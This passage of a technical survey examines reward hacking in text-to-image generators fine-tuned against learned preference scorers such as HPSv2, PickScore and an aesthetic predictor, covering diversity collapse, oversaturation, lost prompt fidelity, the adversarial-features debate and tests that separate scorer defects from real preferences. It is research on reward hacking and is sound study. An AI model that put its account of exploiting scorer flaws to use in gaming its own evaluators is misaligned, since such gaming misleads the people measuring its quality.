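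Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the aesthetic predictor. In their plots, DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but variety fell sharply on both LPIPS and DreamSim, another learned measure of similarity. Agreement with the prompt, measured with ImageReward and HPSv2, also fell sharply. The two papers share several authors, so this experiment is not an independent confirmation of Lee and colleagues' results.

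In another experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic predictor, so the methods trained against a learned approximation of it. One of them, SEIKO, backpropagates the approximation's gradient and includes a KL penalty. Its two versions reached aesthetic scores of 7.49 and 7.80, but their LPIPS distances were only 0.40 and 0.36, and their ImageReward scores were −1.08 and −1.69. The lower ImageReward score is below the average of every generator in Xu and colleagues' original comparison, though the prompts were different. Errors in the approximation may have contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues' own method used the same kind of approximation and scored 1.10 and 1.14 on ImageReward at slightly higher aesthetic scores.

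### When collapse is evidence against the scorer

Clark and colleagues write that "reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and they count the collapse to one high-scoring picture as reward hacking. They consider fast fine-tuning useful because it quickly exposes gaps between what people want and what the scorer measures. Jena and colleagues reply that hacking is unavoidable when training maximises the expected score, so it does not come from deficient scorers.

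Training without a penalty would favour one picture per prompt even if the scorer perfectly predicted the average human rating of any single picture. People might object to getting the same cat every time, but they could not express that objection by rating pictures one at a time, because variety is a property of a set. Collapse alone is therefore not evidence of a bad scorer, and correcting the scorer's ratings would not prevent it. If people do rate the surviving picture above the originals, the rise in score is not reward hacking in the sense of a score that no longer tracks quality.

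The scorer does determine which picture remains. If that picture is garish or has a malformed paw, the scorer has overrated it, and the inequality does not explain why. Jena and colleagues describe hacked pictures as lacking diversity and oversaturated, but their proof explains only the lack of diversity. Clark and colleagues' view holds for faults that a viewer can find in a single picture.

A user study by Jena and colleagues offers indirect evidence of such faults. Thirty-six people compared sets of nine pictures from DRaFT generators with sets made by letting the original generator control the early denoising steps and the DRaFT generator the late ones. Participants preferred the sets made with both generators for quality as well as variety, so the pictures that DRaFT converged on were probably not the ones people liked best. But repetition within the DRaFT sets could also have lowered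 their quality ratings, and the study did not compare DRaFT with the original generators alone.

Maximising the expected score also makes the scorer's errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 pictures are equally good, and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest score will then be about 0.65 above the true value. A generator that keeps all 1,000 pictures is barely affected because the errors average out, but one that keeps only the highest-scoring picture has selected the one the scorer overrates most. The objective alone would make the generator collapse onto one picture here, but the scorer's errors would determine which one.

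### One style for many subjects

A scorer that uses the prompt can still produce a uniform style. Clark and colleagues used HPSv2 to train the generator that learned a style on 45 animal names and applied it to unrelated subjects. The inequality does not predict this shared style, because the ideal generator under HPSv2 would produce a different picture for each prompt. But the generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so a shared style is expected if much the same look raises the score for most prompts.

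Clark and colleagues' transfer tests support this. They trained two generators against HPSv2, one on prompts from Pick-a-Pic and the other on HPSv2's own training prompts, then compared them on HPSv2's test prompts. The generator trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts averaged 0.3332, and its gain was more than four fifths of the other's.

Photographs benefited least from the transfer. The generator trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts achieved 84% to 88% of the other generator's gain on animation, concept art and paintings, but only 68% on photographs. A painterly look would produce this pattern, because it suits the first three categories but not photographs. The training prompts could also be responsible, for example if the Pick-a-Pic set contained fewer requests for photographs than the other set.

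The generator that drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing came from Clark and colleagues' largest run. It lasted twice as long as their other large runs and maximised

$$10\,r_{\text{PickScore}}+2\,r_{\text{HPSv2}}+0.05\,r_{\text{aesthetic}}.$$

The aesthetic predictor may have had considerable influence despite its small coefficient, because the scorers' gradients differ greatly in size and Clark and colleagues chose the coefficients by looking at the resulting pictures. Part of the preference for detail could therefore come from this predictor, which does not take the prompt into account.

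Clark and colleagues call these failures over-generalisation, meaning that the generator applied a preference for detail to prompts where it was inappropriate. This description fits if the scorers gave plain drawings higher scores than elaborate ones when the prompt asked for a plain drawing. If they scored the elaborate drawings higher even for those prompts, the generator followed its scorers correctly. Clark and colleagues do not report how the scorers rated the two kinds of drawing.

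### Agreement with the prompt

The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, so its gradient does not train the generator to keep images faithful to the prompt. If a change in the adapter turns a requested frog into a generic furry animal, the score does not fall as long as the picture is equally attractive. Such mismatches can accumulate uncorrected during training.

Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. ImageReward fell from 0.90 to 0.19 when they trained with DRaFT against the aesthetic predictor. The average is imprecise, because the standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.64. ImageReward also reflects visual quality, so distorted pictures could account for some of the fall. Lee and colleagues' curves show that CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP's embeddings of the picture and prompt match, also dropped sharply.

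The aesthetic predictor takes a CLIP embedding of the picture as input, so training against it shifts that embedding. If CLIPScore uses the same version of CLIP, the shift could lower the score even when the picture still shows the right animal. ImageReward is built on BLIP and does not have this problem. Both scores fell despite their different weaknesses, so a real loss of prompt fidelity is likely. A policy-gradient method in the same comparison also lowered ImageReward scores, so the loss does not require the scorer's gradient.

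The search methods help show that the loss of prompt fidelity comes from neglect rather than a conflict between beauty and accuracy. DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score with an ImageReward of 1.07, and DAV exceeded that aesthetic score with an ImageReward of 0.95. Images can therefore score well on the aesthetic predictor and still fit their prompts, at least when the prompt is just the name of an animal.

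Clark and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of scorer, rewarding only CLIP's similarity between picture and prompt, with no reward for appearance. The similarity rose as intended, but picture quality declined after many training steps.

HPSv2 and PickScore depend on both the image and the prompt, and training against them can improve how well images match their prompts. Clark and colleagues report that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a faithful picture for "a raccoon washing dishes" less than half the time, whereas the generator from their largest run almost always did. This is weak evidence about HPSv2 or PickScore individually, because the original model left a lot of room for improvement on this prompt and the new generator was trained on a mixture of scorers.

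Jena and colleagues found the opposite on a much larger set of prompts. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL against HPSv2 and PickScore, using 50,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The models fine-tuned with DRaFT consistently had lower CLIP scores than the originals. Jena and colleagues noticed that these models' pictures looked more like cartoons, which lowered the scores on prompts that asked for a photo.

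Both results could be correct, because a prompt can specify a style as well as a subject. Fine-tuning may have made the generators better at showing a raccoon with dishes but worse at making the scene look like a photograph. Clark and colleagues' largest run is consistent with this, because the generator that succeeded with the raccoon also failed to produce simple drawings when prompted for them. Neither group measured subject and style separately, and CLIP scores combine them.

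HPSv2 and PickScore can lower an image's score when it doesn't match the requested style. Fine-tuning with them can still weaken that match, possibly because a look they score highly raises the score by more than the mismatch lowers it. This would be consistent with HPSv2's instructions to its raters, which put looks ahead of agreement with the prompt.

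## How to tell a predictive feature from a scorer defect

Fine-tuned images alone cannot show whether the scorer has learned a real preference or responds to a pixel pattern that no rater cared about. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them, raise a similar question. Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether these changes exploit real regularities in the training data or errors in one particular network.

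### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. In a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0 .$$

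It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst alteration $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of small ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small alteration to an image can cancel or reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

For a scorer, $y$ is a human rating rather than a label. Subtracting the average rating and dividing by the standard deviation makes $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ the correlation between feature and rating. When raters choose between two images, $y$ is $+1$ if they chose the first and $-1$ if they chose the second, and $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$ replaces $f(x)$.

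Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and the same model works for a scorer:

$$r(x)=b+\sum_f w_f\,f(x).$$

Each feature now has a weight $w_f$ in the scorer and a correlation $\rho_f$ with the ratings. A feature is a scorer defect if it has a weight but no correlation, and a neglected property if it correlates with the ratings but has no weight. If both values are positive, the scorer reflects a real preference, and the feature becomes an inflated predictive feature when fine-tuning increases it past the point where ratings stop rising.

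A predictive feature can be brittle. Suppose, for example, that the measurements of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier then uses the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so an independent measurement with mean $\pm\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ gets the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. Let colour strength have a mean of $\pm1$ and a standard deviation of 1, and let a faint pixel pattern have a mean of $\pm0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, but colour strength gets a weight of 1 and the pattern gets a weight of 10. A shift of 0.2 moves the pattern from one class's average to the other's, while the same change in colour strength takes a shift of 2. A steep gradient along a barely visible pattern can therefore come from a real regularity in the data.

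### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial alterations contain useful features by training a classifier on altered images. For each image in a training set, they picked a new class, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled, with clear pictures of dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

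In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so all dogs might become horses. The second version is harder, because a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a horse. The table gives the percentage of test images that the new classifiers labelled correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

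| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new label set by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Only the alterations connected the images to their new labels, and what the classifier learned from them also worked on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained features that correlate with the classes in ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

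In the random version, a classifier could still learn from a faint trace of a visible feature, a problem Goh (2019) investigated in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a visible feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and small alterations can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but altering an image towards "cat" adds 0.1 and altering it towards "dog" subtracts 0.1, so a weak correlation appears. *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, replies that the second version avoids this problem because a dog relabelled as a cat still has a value near $-1$, so the visible feature points to the wrong class.

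### Alterations that exploit one network's errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that alterations without any useful features also exist. He searched for changes that made one classifier $f$ report a chosen class $t$ while ten similar classifiers $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights, still reported the true class $y$. In symbols, he minimised

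$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $L$ is the classification error. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to any colour value, these alterations fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial alterations fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, this time using each image's original class to determine its new label. A classifier trained on ordinary alterations labelled 23.7% of clean test images correctly, while one trained on his constructed alterations labelled 2.5% correctly. The second result is well below chance because that classifier had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

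These constructed alterations are the closest counterpart to a scorer defect. They raise one network's output but have little effect on other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that the alterations that failed to transfer to other networks were the same ones that were useless for training, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

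Another of Nakkiran's examples suggests how rating data could produce defects. He trained a classifier to distinguish all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise, after reversing 10% of the labels. A simple rule could still classify these images correctly if each pixel changed by up to 0.9, but once the network had memorised nearly all its training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust. Raters disagree far more than 10% of the time, and ImageReward overfitted early in its training, so memorised noise is a plausible source of defects.

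Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of alteration are. They trained four extra copies of a classifier and checked whether each successful alteration also changed the copies' average output. If that output shifted by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes concerned, the alteration probably exploited an error specific to the original network, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful alterations met this criterion when each colour value could change by at most 1/255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. At the larger limit, most successful alterations used features that the copies shared.

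Fine-tuning a generator changes images by much more than 8/255, which suggests that shared features should also account for much of its effect. But the comparison is loose, because fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and has no fixed limit on how much an image can change.

Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes also distinguished ordinary adversarial images from those made with Nakkiran's method. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary images stayed in the target class, while 85.7% of the Nakkiran images returned to their correct class. A similar check on scorers would take little compute. If cropping or slightly rotating an image from the fine-tuned model removes most of its gain in score but barely affects the original image's score, the gain probably depended on a fragile pixel pattern.

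### Disputes over what counts as a feature

Nakkiran rejects the 2019 definition as vacuous. He argues that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data and differs only elsewhere. For instance, a function might equal saturation on every image that people rated but respond to something quite different on unrated images. Fitting to the ratings cannot distinguish this function from saturation, and fine-tuning moves the generator towards unrated images.

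Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) describes a related feature, the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. For a scorer, the sum might be saturation plus a response to a faint grid that has nothing to do with ratings. The sum correlates with ratings because saturation does, and a tiny alteration can reverse it because the grid is easy to change. It meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the exploitable part is a defect.

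Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures, but they argue that mixtures don't explain their experimental result. If they did, the alterations would have changed only the grid, and a classifier trained on grids would have failed on ordinary photographs. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a change is predictive than the definition alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue for a stricter standard, that a feature should be useful for several kinds of learning, including kinds that need no labels. They made one set of images containing only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and another containing robust features, then trained networks on each set in four ways. They divided each network's classification accuracy by the accuracy it reached when trained on natural images. The table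 shows three of these ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

| Type of learning | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of learning. These features are still predictive, because they correlate with the labels, but the conclusion weakens the argument from transfer. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same large version of CLIP, so a change that raises both scores could exploit a shortcut they inherited from CLIP. ImageReward started from BLIP, so it provides a more independent check.

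A brittle, or non-robust, feature can also be part of a visible one. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) give the example of a classifier that responds to the texture of a dog's nose, which is part of the dog's overall shape. They trained classifiers on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing.

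On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, the classifiers trained with random labels scored between 24.3% and 31.4%, and those trained with labels set by the original class scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the second group scored only 11.1% to 14.3%, against 10% for guessing. Some non-robust features therefore respond to the same patterns as visible ones. A scorer might likewise respond to high contrast along edges because well-focused photographs have crisp edges. Pushing that response too far could produce bright outlines that no rater liked, even though the raters did prefer well-focused photographs.

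### Four explanations and their predictions

A reported change in fine-tuned images could be an inflated predictive feature, a scorer defect, a neglected property, or an effect of the objective itself. These explanations predict different but overlapping results.

| Explanation | Visible to people? | Held-out scorers | Human rating data | If the scorer is smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated predictive feature | yes | also rise, at least at first | feature correlates with ratings | change persists |
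| Scorer defect | sometimes | rise little, unless they share the defect | no correlation | narrow defects fade, broad ones persist |
| Neglected property | yes, as a loss | fall if they measure the property | property correlates with ratings | loss persists |
| Effect of the objective | in a set of images | may still rise | ratings of single images cannot show it | loss persists |

Loss of variety is the main example of the fourth explanation, because maximising the expected score favours producing one image per prompt with almost any scorer. A non-robust predictive feature would be hard to see, but it would still correlate with ratings and often transfer to other scorers.

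The correlation with ratings matches the definitions most closely, but it can also mislead. HPSv2's raters compared images from different generators. If the better generators also used stronger colour, saturation would correlate with the raters' choices even if nobody cared about saturation. Saturation would still be a predictive feature, and HPSv2 could learn it, but raising the saturation of a finished image would not make people like it more. Comparing only images from the same generator would remove much of this problem.

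Smoothing means replacing the score of an image with its average score over many small random changes. Consider how the score varies as the image changes by an amount $u$ in one direction, and suppose it combines a steady slope with a ripple:

$$r(u)=wu+a\sin(ku).$$

Averaging over normally distributed changes with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

$$\bar r(u)=wu+a\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(ku).$$

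With $w=0.3$, $a=0.01$ and $k=100$, the ripple never adds more than 0.01 to the score, but its slope reaches 1, more than three times the steady slope. After smoothing with $\sigma=0.03$, the ripple's slope reaches only about 0.01, while the steady slope is unchanged, so a gradient method would follow the steady slope. A change that disappears under smoothing was probably a narrow defect. The steady slope could itself be a defect, so a change that survives could have any of the four explanations.

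Crawford and colleagues found a similar split in classifiers by using sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that still work well after a small shift. At the 1/255 limit, the share of adversarial bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average alteration needed to change predictive features was 0.013 per colour value with or without this training. Because the training shifts the network's weights and not the image, these results are only an indirect guide to what smoothing a scorer would do.

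### Why saturation looks inflated and not brittle

A non-robust feature is one that a very small alteration can reverse, and overall saturation does not change much under very small alterations. Suppose an alteration can shift a feature by at most $s$ standard deviations. Since $y\,f(x+\delta)$ is then never lower than $y\,f(x)-s|y|$, and the average of $|y|$ is at most 1 for standardised ratings,

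$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\rho-s .$$

A pixel's colour strength can be measured as its largest colour value minus its smallest, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no colour value can change by more than 2/255, the image's average colour strength can change by at most 4/255, or 0.016. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this average has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the rated images and a correlation of 0.2 with the ratings. Then $s$ is about 0.13, and a correlation of at least 0.07 remains after the worst alteration.

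With a limit of 8/255, $s$ would be about 0.52 and the guarantee would no longer hold. The formal label therefore depends on which alterations count as small, and a weak preference is easier to reverse than a strong one. But the colour changes in fine-tuned images are obvious, so they can be explained without a brittle feature. Inflation is a better explanation, because viewers in the vision studies liked slightly richer colour but disliked much richer colour.

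A defect can also be visible, since fine-tuning does not limit the size of the change. Visible saturation is therefore evidence against a non-robust feature, but it does not show that HPSv2 learned its response to colour from raters. The strong colour could even be a by-product, while a less obvious pattern raises the score. Restoring the original colour strength to fine-tuned images and scoring them again would test this. If most of the gain in score remained, colour was not the main cause.

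### Mice with cat fur

Clark and colleagues' mice, which gained cat-like fur but mostly kept their shape, are useful here because the training labels of the network that rated them are known. That network was ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The reward was the negative cross-entropy,

$$r(x)=\log p_{\text{cat}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the cat class. In Clark and colleagues' tests, bears and dogs took on cat-like textures too.

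Cat fur is a predictive feature because photographs of cats usually show it. The classifier went wrong because it gave texture so much weight that cat fur could outweigh the shape of a mouse, a combination its training photographs would rarely have contained. This error did not require an invisible pattern or an accidental response. It is close to an inflated predictive feature, except that training also put the feature on the wrong animal.

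Clark and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier's bias towards texture, which earlier research had reported. The generator may also have contributed, since the prompt still asked for a mouse, which would help to preserve its shape, and fine-tuning through the late denoising steps changes texture more easily than layout. Testing the classifier on cat-shaped animals with mouse fur and mouse-shaped animals with cat fur would show how much of the effect comes from the classifier alone. The sample images also don't rule out a hidden pattern beneath the fur. Running them through a second classifier trained from different starting weights would help to check for one.

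This reward also has a limit that preference scorers lack in practice. Its slope with respect to the classifier's raw output for "cat" is $1-p_{\text{cat}}$, which falls to a hundredth of its maximum once the classifier is 99% sure. HPSv2's score stayed far below its maximum even in the long training runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training with HPSv2 can therefore keep amplifying a predictive feature long after people would have been satisfied.

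### Retraining a scorer on hacked images

The relabelling experiment suggests a more decisive test for scorers. The first step is to fine-tune a generator against a scorer $r$ until its images are clearly hacked. The next is to generate each scene several times from the same prompt and noise, with the adapter at different strengths from 0 to 1. Subtracting the strength-0 image's score from the scores of the others in its group leaves only the gain from fine-tuning. A fresh scorer is then trained to predict these gains from the images and tested on people's choices between ordinary images, such as those in Pick-a-Pic.

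If the fresh scorer does better than guessing, at least some of the changes that raised $r$ also correlate with human preference in ordinary images; if it doesn't, a defect becomes more likely. In the harder version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the new classifier kept about 40% of the original's advantage over guessing. If the original scorer were 70% accurate and a fresh scorer kept the same share of its advantage, the fresh scorer would be 58% accurate. With 500 test pairs and no ties, guessing would give between 45.6% and 54.4% in 95% of trials, so it would be unlikely to produce 58%.

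Even if the fresh scorer only copies the old one's features, it would perform badly on real images if those features weren't predictive there. Eric Wallace raised a similar objection about copying to the 2019 experiment, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features was what they had in mind. Suppose a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second classifier trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs because many of them do sit on green backgrounds.

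The starting network matters more, because a fresh scorer built on CLIP would already contain features that predict human choices and might do better than guessing for that reason alone. The fresh scorer should therefore start from a network unrelated to $r$, and its result should count only if it predicts human choices better than a control version trained on the same images with their gains shuffled.

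A stricter design would copy the version in which visible content contradicts the label. The experimenter would take pairs in which people preferred image A to image B, and alter B until $r$ scores it higher. People would then have to judge each pair again, because the changes from fine-tuning are visible, whereas Ilyas and colleagues could assume that their alterations were too small to change what people saw. The experimenter would keep only the pairs in which people still preferred A, and train the fresh scorer to choose B. Accuracy above 50% on ordinary pairs would then have to come from the alteration. Accuracy below 50% would mean that the fresh scorer had learned ordinary quality in reverse, as Nakkiran's classifier learned to give visible content the wrong labels.

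A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. Suppose the hacked images have stronger colour, which raters liked in moderation, and a faint grid that no rater cared about. The grid might indicate the adapter's strength more reliably than colour does, so the fresh scorer could learn the grid alone and then fail on ordinary images. To reduce this risk, the experimenter could train one fresh scorer on originals edited to match only the colour of the hacked images, and another on originals edited to match only their fine texture.

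For colour, measuring the correlation between saturation and ratings directly would take less work than retraining. Retraining is more useful for patterns that nobody can name or measure. Even a successful result would show only that a feature is predictive, so people would also need to rate the images at each adapter strength to find the point beyond which they no longer prefer the feature.

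## Whether the same changes appear under other scorers and without gradients

If stronger colour or a loss of variety appears only when models are trained against one scorer, that scorer's errors are a likely cause. If the same change appears in policy-gradient training, which never uses the scorer's gradient, it does not depend on pixel patterns that can be found only with that gradient.

### From PickScore to HPSv2

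Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 against PickScore and then scored its images with HPSv2. With DRaFT-LV, the average HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2870. Training against HPSv2 itself raised it to 0.3536, so training against PickScore produced about a fifth of that gain. With DRaFT-1, it produced 23%.

A fifth is still a lot on the HPSv2 scale. The PickScore-trained generator beat Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best unmodified generator in the comparison, by nearly as much as Dreamlike Photoreal beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

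The share does not measure how much of the direct gain was a real improvement, though, because the PickScore run may have changed the generator less. Its HPSv2 gain would then be smaller even if both scorers rewarded the same things. A better measure would divide the HPSv2 gain by the PickScore gain in the same run, then compare the result with the same ratio among unmodified generators.

A more serious problem is that both scorers started from the same version of CLIP, OpenCLIP-H. The rise in HPSv2 scores shows that the training did more than exploit PickScore's own errors, but it may still have exploited a defect that both scorers inherited from OpenCLIP-H.

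Clark and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training against HPSv2 and using PickScore to detect overfitting. They compared three ways to limit overfitting: reducing the adapter's strength, stopping earlier, and penalising the squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned networks. Reducing the adapter's strength preserved the PickScore gains best. Two generators with the same HPSv2 score can therefore differ in PickScore, even though both scorers started from the same network. The penalty may have done worse because it applied only to the last denoising step, while the adapter changes every step.

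### Scorers with different origins

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report transfer between scorers that a shared CLIP defect cannot explain. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ReFL, using one of two scorers. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. DiNa-LRM is built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself and rates the latent instead of the decoded picture. In both cases, the score from PickScore, the held-out scorer, rose along with the training score.

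DiNa-LRM never receives the decoded pixels, so it is unlikely to reward the same fragile pixel patterns as PickScore. The early gains therefore probably include features that people like, or at least features that correlated with people's choices in both scorers' training data. But the runs lasted only 150 updates of 256 images, or 38,400 images, about a quarter as many as in the long DRaFT runs, and a held-out score that rises at first can fall later.

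Liu and colleagues report that long training against a latent scorer can also add objects that were not in the prompt or make the style drift. They warn that such a scorer may miss faults that appear only in the pixels. These problems suggest that replacing CLIP does not remove reward hacking. The main experiments used ReFL, a gradient-based method, so they don't show whether the same problems occur without gradients.

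Transfer was much weaker between ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, and the CLIP-based aesthetic predictor. When Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 with ReFL, its ImageReward score rose by 1.12 but its aesthetic score rose by only 0.06. For comparison, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.12 higher on the aesthetic predictor than unmodified Stable Diffusion 2. Some of the difference between the ImageReward and aesthetic gains is expected, because ImageReward also rewards agreement with the prompt, which the aesthetic predictor ignores.

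### What policy-gradient training can find

Policy-gradient training can only reinforce differences that appear among the pictures it samples. Suppose half the pictures contain a faint pattern that raises the score slightly, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in average score between pictures with and without the pattern then has a standard error of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}$$

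after $n$ pictures. Zhang and colleagues used 2,048 pictures per training step in their policy-gradient runs, which gives a standard error of 0.044. A pattern worth 0.1 points would stand out within one step. A pattern worth 0.001 points would still be lost in the noise after 1,000 steps, when the standard error is 0.0014. Backpropagation calculates the effect of either pattern from a single picture.

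A change that appears with both backpropagation and policy-gradient training does not need the scorer's pixel gradient. It could still result from a defect in the scorer, if it appears often enough in the samples and raises the score enough for policy-gradient training to reinforce it. A change that appears only with backpropagation may depend on the scorer's gradient, but the policy-gradient run may also have been too short or too tightly constrained to produce it.

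### Strong colour without the scorer's gradient

The clearest case of oversaturation without gradients comes from Hong and colleagues' experiments with Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Janus-Pro has no denoising steps, so a preference for late steps cannot explain the oversaturation either.

One study trained the same generator on the same prompts against four rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Training against HPS alone produced vivid, often oversaturated pictures and lowered the Grounding DINO score. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the saturation. Grounding DINO and the vision-language model, each used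 alone, produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Since the training method was the same each time, HPS is the likely source of the strong colour.

PickScore did not rise consistently during the HPS run, although both scorers are based on CLIP. A shared base network therefore does not guarantee that gains on one scorer transfer to another, at least on this generator. The HPS run became unstable soon after 1,200 steps, and its scores began to collapse.

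The pictures improved overall with some generators but not others. The table shows ratings by GPT-4o, a vision-language model, on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. The ArtifactReward rows add a scorer that uses another vision-language model to check pictures for unrealistic artefacts.

| Generator | Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
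| Janus-Pro-1B | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS training improved the smaller generator on all three measures, even though its pictures were often oversaturated, but it reduced the larger generator's realism and consistency. The smaller generator may have had enough basic faults that fixing them made its pictures more realistic despite the oversaturation, while the larger one had less room to improve.

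Adding ArtifactReward made the colours more balanced and the pictures more realistic, but it lowered the aesthetic ratings. The ArtifactReward prompt for the vision-language model covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, but not saturation. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic ratings to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings also rise to some extent with stronger colour, which makes them a poor check for oversaturation.

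Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model against ImageReward using policy gradients, and describe its pictures as having finer details, vivid colours and high contrast. Human raters preferred these pictures to the original model's 80.3% of the time, so stronger colour and contrast can accompany a real improvement. This fits the account that raters like these features in moderation and fine-tuning sometimes exaggerates them, although the raters may have preferred the pictures for other reasons.

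DanceGRPO, which also trains diffusion models without the scorer's gradient, pairs HPSv2.1 with a CLIP score. If Shen and colleagues are right that this pairing is meant to limit oversaturation, HPSv2.1 has the same effect on colour even when its gradient isn't used. But their remark is second-hand and weaker evidence than the Janus-Pro comparison.

Strong colour can also appear without a preference scorer. Zhang and colleagues rewarded variety in skin tone when they trained a generator with RAFT, a method that repeatedly selects the generator's highest-scoring pictures and trains on them. They found the portraits oversaturated and less realistic. Guidance may be the cause, since RAFT trains the generator on its own guided pictures and then applies guidance again in the next round. Stronger colour after fine-tuning is therefore not always evidence of what the scorer rewards. A control run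 with a reward unrelated to appearance would show how much colour the training procedure adds.

### Similar pictures and ignored prompts

The collapse under the aesthetic predictor also occurs without using its gradient. *PRDP* tests DDPO, a 2023 policy-gradient method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 45 animal names as prompts. After 250 rounds of 512 scored pictures each, the model ignored the prompt and produced similar pictures for every animal.

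PRDP also uses only the scores, but it includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal generator $p^*$ under this penalty gives, for any two pictures $a$ and $b$ made from the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p_0(a)}-\log\frac{p^*(b)}{p_0(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

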